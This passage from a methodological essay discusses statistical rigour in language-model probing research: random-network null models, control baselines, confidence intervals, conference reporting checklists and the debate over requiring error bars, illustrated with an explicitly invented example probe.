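*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "responses" using the standard analyses of the time. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on an untrained BERT with random weights. Using 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and an analysis they deliberately left uncorrected, they got plausible findings about sentiment.

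Their remedy is a null model, here a randomly initialised network that goes through exactly the same procedure. With B such networks,

p = (1 + number of null models scoring at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The added 1s keep the false-positive rate at or below its nominal level for any B.

They applied the test to each layer of BERT. For sentiment, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained linear probes with 10-fold cross-validation. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks. Méloux and colleagues caution against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after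 random layers, so the relevant question is how much the trained model adds. The non-significant sentiment result is also not evidence of no difference, especially since the trained model's lead over the random networks grew in later layers.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used 20 random networks, and the November 2026 revision uses 100, with the same findings. The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. If the trained network beats all 20, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the 0.05 threshold for a single test. A Bonferroni correction over 12 layers requires p ≤ 0.05/12 = 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, or 0.119 after correction, so the part-of-speech result for the middle layers is significant only when each layer is tested on its own, without the correction.

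A single test can cover all the layers with less computation. For each random network, the researcher standardises the score at every layer by the mean and spread of the random networks' scores at that layer, then records the highest standardised score. Comparing the trained network's standardised scores with these maxima corrects for the search over layers, and 100 random networks are then enough to reach a p-value of 0.0099 for the whole family of layers.

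Their third experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. They predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured R², the share of variance the probe explains. R² was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. So the trained layers add spatial structure, but most of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

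Each kind of control addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Always predict the commonest class | Whether activations and labels are related at all |
| Same activations, shuffled labels | Whether the score could be chance or overfitting |
| Random directions in activation space | Whether this probe's direction is special |
| All weights random | Whether training the base model matters |
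| Trained embeddings, random layers | Whether the layers add to the embeddings |
| A different, weaker model | Whether the prompt alone gives the answer away |

A study can pass one control and fail another. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for signs that models had memorised particular texts. Probes with shuffled labels scored near chance, but the average accuracy gap was 0.188 for a randomly initialised Pythia-70M and 0.323 for the pretrained one, so more than half of the effect came from the architecture. The shuffled-label control alone would not have shown this. The gap peaked in the first layer of the random network and at depth four in the trained one.

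*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that an attention probe predicted the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, against 32% for a linear probe. The researchers also trained an identical attention probe on random labels. It did no better than chance, and they concluded that the real probe reads out information instead of computing the answer itself. The control can't support this conclusion, because a probe trained on labels unrelated to the answers will score at chance on the answers however much it can compute. Training the same attention probe on a weaker or untrained model would be a better check.

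*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used that kind of control. Its probes predicted from a 70-billion-parameter model's activations whether a response would go off track, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. At the later layers they beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. An identical probe on a model of about one billion parameters, which had never produced those responses, still reached 0.72, because the prompts that send the larger model off track tend to be more ambiguous. The 14-point difference between the two models is a fairer measure of what is specific to the larger one, although some of it may arise because the larger model represents the same prompts better.

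### What a precise score leaves open

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows that a precise score can mean little. The study asked whether a language model uses the same mechanism when it silently "corrects" a passage from memory as when it answers questions against a misleading text. Yen trained a probe on question-answering conflicts and applied it, without retraining, to 170 claims where the model had either restored the true year or copied an altered one. At the last layer the AUROC was 0.98, with an interval of 0.96 to 0.99.

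Random directions in activation space, scored on the same claims at the same layer, had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91, because the two groups of claims differ so much that an arbitrary direction can often separate them. A permutation test on the highest AUROC over 21 layers gave the smallest possible p-value, but it tested only whether the labels were related to the activations, which they clearly were. Only the last layer remained significant when compared with 2,000 random directions using Holm's correction, and no layer did when Yen drew the random directions to match the spread of the claims' own activations. With only 100 shuffled-label probes, no layer could have been significant, because the smallest possible p-value of about 0.01 becomes 0.21 after correction over 21 layers.

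A bootstrap interval of 0.96 to 0.99 therefore correctly describes how well this direction separates such claims, but it gives almost no information about whether the two behaviours share a mechanism. More data would not change that. With a million test examples, the running example's interval would shrink to 0.903 ± 0.0006, but a probe on a random network would get an interval just as narrow.

Comparison with null models can show that training put the information in the model, which is a stronger claim than that a probe can decode it. But no probe score can show whether the model uses the information, even when compared with a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* acknowledges this limit of its own probes and tests whether changing the activations changes the responses. In Basu and colleagues' medical study, the best probe separated the cases almost perfectly, yet one method of editing the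 activations corrected none of the emergencies that the model had missed. That failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the edit may have been the wrong one. For a claim about use, the relevant interval is the one around the change in behaviour.

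## What reviewers and venues ask for, and what papers report

Large machine learning and language processing conferences now require a reporting checklist with every submission. Authors can usually meet the requirement on error bars by reporting an interval that leaves out the main source of uncertainty, or by giving a reason for not reporting any.

### The written rules

Under the *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, authors had to define the evaluation measure for every result and give the validation score behind each test score. For results from several experiments, such as a hyperparameter search, they also had to give the exact number of runs, how they chose the settings, and summary statistics such as a mean, variance or error bars. For every dataset, they had to give the number of examples and the label distribution.

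Under these rules, a paper about the invented probe would report its class counts (800, 170 and 30) and its macro-F1 formula. It would need error bars only if the study involved several experiments. Training a probe at each of 32 layers and keeping the best one probably counts as several experiments, because it is effectively a hyperparameter search, but training a single probe at a layer fixed in advance would not.

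NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its checklist in the same year. The first version's only line on statistics asked whether authors reported error bars, for example over random seeds. From 2023, authors could give other information about statistical significance instead. NeurIPS added detailed guidelines in 2024, and authors reprint them at the end of their papers. The guidelines reprinted in *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) and *ARA* (2026) have the same wording, so the demands have not changed since.

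To answer yes to the current question, NeurIPS expects authors to

- give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind the main claims
- name the source of variation, such as the train/test split or the initial weights
- explain how they calculated the error bars and what they assumed
- make clear whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error
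- avoid symmetric bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates.

Most of this is good advice for probes. For example, the rule against impossible values excludes a Wald interval for the recall of a probe that finds 29 of the 30 members of a class, because the interval's upper end would be 1.03.

Less helpfully, NeurIPS prefers that authors report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than a 96% interval if they have not checked that their errors are normal. This avoids claiming a specific coverage, but most readers will treat two sigma as a 95% interval anyway. A Wilson or bootstrap interval would be more useful to them.

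The guidelines also let authors choose which variation to report. Someone could fit a penalised logistic regression five times on the same data, get a standard deviation of zero, describe it accurately and answer yes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatically generated explanations of network features, answers yes and points to confidence intervals for one kind of result in one table. A reviewer has to read the paper to find out whether those intervals cover its main claims.

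Other questions on the checklist partly fill this gap. Authors have to state how they chose hyperparameters, which in a probing study should include the layer. They also have to confirm that their claims reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise, which matters when they probed only one base model.

NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" to the checklist question on error bars if they give a justification, and one of its example justifications is that error bars would take too much compute. It rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Reviewers see the answers, and the final checklist appears with the paper. NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers in its handbook that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection and that authors deserve credit for being open about limitations.

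*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, reports success rates without error bars and explains that API costs ruled out extra seeds. That is a fair reason for not measuring variation between runs, but an interval over the test tasks can be computed from the results of one run. In probing studies, limited compute is a good reason only for not retraining the base model.

The instructions to reviewers are much less specific. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether a submission is technically sound, whether theory or experiments support its claims, and whether the authors are honest about its weaknesses, but its reviewing guidelines don't mention error bars, seeds or intervals. A reviewer who wants an interval therefore has to argue that the claim lacks support without one.

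The argument for reporting uncertainty is easy to make for negative results, which NeurIPS now treats as a separate type of contribution with a high bar. For example, if a paper presents 30 correct out of 48 as evidence that a layer lacks a property, the probe's true accuracy could still be fairly high.

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. Its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* asks for error bars or other summary statistics and suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals as one option. Authors should make clear whether a number comes from a single run, the best of several seeds or an average. They also have to report the size of each data split, because a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one.

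Two further items are relevant to probes. Authors have to name the software and settings they used to compute a measure, which would show how the code handles a class that is missing from a resample. They also have to state which data they used to tune hyperparameters, and this should not be the held-out evaluation set except in special circumstances. If the layer counts as a hyperparameter, picking the layer with the best test score breaks this rule.

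A justified "no" is acceptable here too. However, ACL Rolling Review rejects without review submissions that systematically give neither a section reference nor a justification. Since December 2024, it may also do so in egregious cases, such as a "yes" to every question, including those that do not apply.

ACL Rolling Review's *ARR peer review guidelines* give reviewers a list of common problems with codes they can cite. R5 is missing or inappropriate assessment of statistical significance. Under R5, the main results should ideally have error bars, intervals or tests, and the paper should explain the calculation and the sources of variation. R1 is presenting the best result from an unknown number of trials. R2 is making claims about a population that the sample does not represent, such as drawing conclusions about language models in general from models of one size.

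Under H13 of the same guidelines, reviewers can suggest an extra experiment, but its absence is a reason to reject only if they can show that the paper's claim depends on it. A bootstrap interval barely counts as an experiment because it reuses stored predictions. Retraining a probe with five seeds is a small experiment, and training ten new base models is a very large one. A reviewer could justify asking for the new base models only if the paper makes claims about a training method or about models in general.

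| What authors have to report | NAACL 2021 | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set size | yes | data splits | yes |
| Class counts | yes | no | not by name |
| Definition of the measure | yes | no | software and settings |
| Number of runs | yes | as a limitation | yes |
| What the error bars capture | no | yes | in reviewer guidelines |
| Standard deviation or standard error | no | yes | no |
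| How they chose the settings | yes | yes | yes, and not on test data |
| Groups of related test examples | no | as a limitation | as a limitation |
| Per-class scores | no | no | no |

A paper could therefore satisfy all three venues with a macro-F1 of 0.771 and never show how uncertain the F1 of the rarest class is.

### Public reviews

Written rules do not show what reviewers of probing papers ask for in practice or what authors add in response. The evidence here includes no individual reviews, so it is unclear how strictly reviewers apply the rules.

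Public data on what reviewers ask for are uneven. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in. A reviewer's complaint about missing intervals will therefore often stay private if it helped get the paper rejected.

The ACL Rolling Review Data Collection gathers reviews with the consent of authors and reviewers, and has released data for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its organisers started it partly because earlier collections were skewed towards papers with better scores. The newer protocol includes scores from before and after the authors' reply. A researcher could combine these with the first and final versions of each paper to see whether authors added intervals to their tables after a reviewer asked for them.

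### Calls from within interpretability research

Some interpretability researchers want more than the venues require. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how researchers find circuits. A circuit is a set of connections, or edges, within a network that appears to carry out a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers take pairs of inputs, one normal and one corrupted, and score each edge by how much the output changes when the edge's value comes from the corrupted input. They then average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. The published circuit is a point estimate, like a probe's accuracy.

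Méloux and colleagues studied three language tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each dataset, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples and reran the whole circuit search on each. The average Jaccard index between circuits, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 edges each with that index share about 14 edges.

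When they used newly generated datasets instead of resamples, the average index rose to 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.799. They suggest that sampling noise changes the specific edges while the general mechanism is more robust. This explanation is incomplete, because a new dataset of the same size has as much sampling noise as a bootstrap resample. The bootstrap is less reliable for all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether an edge is included, than for averages, so it may exaggerate the instability.

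The researchers' own choices could matter even more than the data. On a task that required predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, two variants of one search method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they performed about equally well, each disagreeing with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs.

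Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and disclosing how the circuit depends on the search settings and the type of corruption. They tentatively suggest an average index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their study covers one family of search methods and three simple tasks. It also counts every edge as equally important, so an unstable circuit could still contain a stable core.

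They encourage similar analyses of other interpretability methods. For a probe, this would mean resampling the training data, refitting at every layer and choosing the layer again each time, then reporting the spread of scores and of chosen layers. With 100 resamples and 32 layers, that requires fitting 3,200 small classifiers, but the researcher computes the activations only once. The researcher has to set aside the test examples before resampling, or copies of one example could end up in both the training and test sets.

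The LessWrong post *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, by a neuroscience researcher who also works on interpretability, allows more leeway on most statistical assumptions than on independence. The author ran a small language model on 50 exam questions, saved one layer's activations at every token, and trained a classifier to identify which response a token came from. With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A probe meant to predict whether a response is correct could therefore score well by recognising responses it saw in training. The post recommends cross-validation that keeps all of a response's tokens in the same fold, or using one token per response. The venues' checklists mention independence only as an example of an assumption that authors might discuss.

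Another question is which models a finding should apply to. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that focus on the previous token, using nine training seeds of each of four small Pythia language models. The heads appeared at about the same point in training in every seed, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more. If probing results behave similarly, a claim about when a property becomes decodable is more likely to hold for another training seed than a claim about a specific layer. Trott studied attention patterns in small models, so this is only a reason to be cautious about layer numbers.

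### The case against requiring error bars

In a July 2025 blog post, the computer scientist Ben Recht criticised the growth of the NeurIPS checklist. He thought the original question about error bars was reasonable, because the results of some training methods vary a lot from run to run. But he saw no benefit in making authors account for normal approximations, and he found it telling that NeurIPS asks for such details without requiring authors to release code.

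In a follow-up post, *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) argues more broadly that machine learning has advanced through open data, code that others can rerun and competition on shared tests, while significance tests and error bars have mostly provided bad guidance. He thinks systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and that readers can try the code and judge for themselves. The only requirement he supports is a stronger norm of openness about code, data and models.

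Recht's point about systematic error holds for many probing results. In the study of medical emergencies by Basu and colleagues, a physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those described hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 described hazards. A probe that detected only whether the physician wrote a case would have an AUROC of 0.83. The narrow interval around the real probe's 0.982 does not measure how much of the score comes from this difference between the two sources.

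However, checking for a systematic error often makes sampling error a concern again. The obvious check is to compute the AUROC within each source. With only 12 hazards among the real messages, an AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.044 and would be hard to interpret without an interval.

The argument that readers can run the code is weaker for probes. Rerunning a penalised logistic regression on the same activations and split gives 0.903 every time, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show how the probe would score on another 1,000 test examples. Competition also works best for methods that other people adopt. If a new type of probe fails as a safety monitor, engineers who use it may notice. Fewer people would use a claim that a certain layer represents truth in a way that showed it was wrong.

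Releasing per-example predictions makes intervals easier to check. The invented probe's results for five seeds fit in a file of 5,000 lines, each with an example's identifier, its group, the seed, the true label and the predicted label. Anyone with that file could compute any label-based measure and its interval, choose which unit to resample, and compare the probe with a new one on the same examples. Computing AUROC would require one more column for the probe's scores.

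Recht also argued that a benchmark of 15 hard mathematics questions needs no statistics, because people can look at the answers and even one correct solution is interesting. This does not carry over to probes, because a coin flip would give a correct label on a two-class task half the time. A probe has to be judged by how far its score exceeds chance, and that margin is uncertain on a small test set.

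*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (Jessica Hullman, 2025) replies to Recht's first post. In the comments, Hullman argued that authors often claim from a few comparisons that their method is superior, and asked what would restrain them if venues dropped the requirement. She also objected to error bars that readers cannot interpret. One commenter replied that overgeneralising is a systematic error, which error bars do not correct even though they make a paper look rigorous.

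Error bars can address some overgeneralisation from probing results. By resampling templates or base models, as Sellam and colleagues did in their coreference study, a researcher can measure how far a finding might fail to carry over to new ones.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, agreed that the NeurIPS checklist is far too bureaucratic and that some of its statistical advice is bad. He also has little interest in the endpoints of confidence intervals. But he rejected Recht's description of statistics as a set of arbitrary rules, and argued that checklists can be useful, depending on their content, and that required items should meet a higher standard than optional ones. For probing papers, the items that meet this standard are probably basic facts that readers cannot recover, such as the class counts, the groups in the test set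 and the data used to choose the layer.

### What recent papers print

The following examples are not a survey, so they don't show how common each style of reporting is. Some papers, such as *RAPTOR* and *Encoded but Not Decoded*, report only the spread over seeds.

Other papers bootstrap the test set with the probe held fixed. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) studies probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. Successive steps of a task run resemble each other, so the researchers resampled whole runs from the 20 in the test set. They state that the interval covers only variation between test runs, not uncertainty from the training split, probe training, the template pool or the selection of diagnostics. Other probing papers could use almost the same statement. With only 20 runs, though, a percentile interval is likely to be too narrow even for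 the variation between runs.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tests whether a probe can infer a patient's race from the representations that a language model exports while summarising. The test set has 2,500 examples, 500 for each of five groups. Some patients supply several examples, so the researchers resampled patients while keeping the groups balanced. They describe a probe as consistent with guessing if the interval for its accuracy includes 0.20. Even if the examples were independent, a probe with an accuracy of 0.215 would meet this criterion, because its interval would be 0.199 to 0.231. For a privacy claim, the upper end of the interval matters more, because it shows how much leakage the data cannot rule out.

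*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) combines a bootstrap with a permutation test. Its probes decode how diagnostic evidence bears on a causal question, using 49 pairs of test items. The researchers resampled whole pairs 2,000 times and used the same pairs for both systems in every comparison. They ran 1,000 permutations, which can give a p-value as small as 0.001, and kept related scenarios in the same cross-validation fold. The design is careful, but 49 pairs is a small sample. If a system got both members right in half the pairs, the Wilson interval for that share would be 27 points wide.

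In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used resampling in one experiment and repeated splits in another. In the first, they trained probes to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions and tested them on the same content in other writing styles. The test set had 100 facts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and they resampled whole facts to keep each pair together. In the second, they trained on seven medical specialties and tested on the other eight, using five random partitions. Any two partitions share about four test specialties on average, so the five results are not independent.

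For each model and writing style, Mishra and colleagues reported the layer with the best AUROC on the test statements. They disclose this and compare two other rules for choosing a layer in an appendix. They found that about eight layers typically had intervals overlapping the best layer's. Choosing the best layer on the test set tends to inflate its score. This largely cancels when they compare two styles, because both scores are inflated, but not when they measure the drop on another exam dataset using the layer that did best on the original test set. If 16 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.85 and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the best one would score about 0.02 too high on 100 facts. That is small compared with the drop of 0.21 on one dataset, but a noticeable part of the drop of 0.12 on another.

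| Probing study | Uncertainty reported | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| *RAPTOR* | Standard deviation over five seeds and splits | No separate interval for a fixed probe |
| *Encoded but Not Decoded* | Standard deviation over three seeds | New test items, choice of layer |
| Basu and colleagues | Bootstrap over cases | Choice among 28 layers |
| *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* | Bootstrap over task runs | Retraining, new templates |
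| *Vectors Are Not Neutral* | Bootstrap over patients | Retraining |
| *Same Evidence, Different Target* | Bootstrap over pairs, permutation test | Retraining on other data |
| Mishra and colleagues | Bootstrap over facts, or five partitions | Choice of layer on test data |

Omissions matter more in some studies than in others. Basu and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.954 and 0.982 at all 28 layers, so their conclusion does not depend on which layer they picked. Reporting the lowest and highest scores is an easy way to show this.

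Error bars can also mean different things within one figure, as they do for probes and language models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, so the caption has to explain each kind.

Some papers on related topics keep their main tables short by reporting intervals elsewhere. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) prints point estimates in the main text for readability and puts bootstrap intervals for accuracy and macro-F1 in an appendix. For the smallest model in its first experiment, the accuracy intervals are eight to nine points wide, which a reader of the main text would not know. *World Models in Words* (2026) also omits intervals from its main tables, but it states that none extends more than 2.5 percentage points either way, which is most of what readers need, and releases a file with all of them.

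*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) studies language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Its main intervals treat 6,000 answers as independent, although the answers concern only 20 secret words, with 300 answers each. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same word would reduce the effective sample size to about 194. The researchers therefore repeated their comparisons by resampling words, and again by resampling words and prompts together, and reported how often each comparison came out the same way. This is a practical approach for a paper whose main table already uses the simpler intervals.

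### The model table row

A conventional paper would report the invented probe like this:

| Model | Layer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 14 | 0.903 | 0.771 |

The next version uses the intervals calculated earlier, along with invented details about the validation set and seeds.

| Model, layer | Test examples (A / B / C) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 of A | F1 of B | F1 of C | Seed SD, accuracy |
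|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, 14 | 1,000 (800 / 170 / 30) | 0.903 (0.883–0.920) | 0.771 (0.716–0.827) | 0.945 (0.933–0.956) | 0.749 (0.693–0.797) | 0.621 (0.470–0.751) | 0.010 |

Its caption would read:

> Parentheses show 95% intervals for one trained probe on new examples from the same source. Accuracy has a Wilson interval, macro-F1 (the mean of the class F1 scores) a delta-method interval, and each class F1 a Wilson-type interval. The sampling unit is the example, and no two share a template or entity. Layer 14 had the highest macro-F1 (0.785) of 32 layers on 500 separate validation examples. The last column shows the sample standard deviation over five training runs with the same data but different initial weights and data order. The other columns show the first run. All results come from one copy of the base model.

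The caption appears once, however many rows the table has. If the researchers bootstrapped macro-F1 instead, they would add the number of resamples and the unit they resampled. They chose the first run before seeing any test scores, so the row's score isn't inflated by picking the best of five.

The intervals depend on the test set and the claim. If the 1,000 examples came from 100 templates with a within-template correlation of 0.1, the accuracy interval would widen to 0.874–0.926, and the F1 intervals would need a bootstrap over templates. If the examples were independent but the claim were about the training recipe at layer 14 rather than this one probe, the interval for average accuracy would be 0.882–0.924 and reflect variation across both test examples and seeds.
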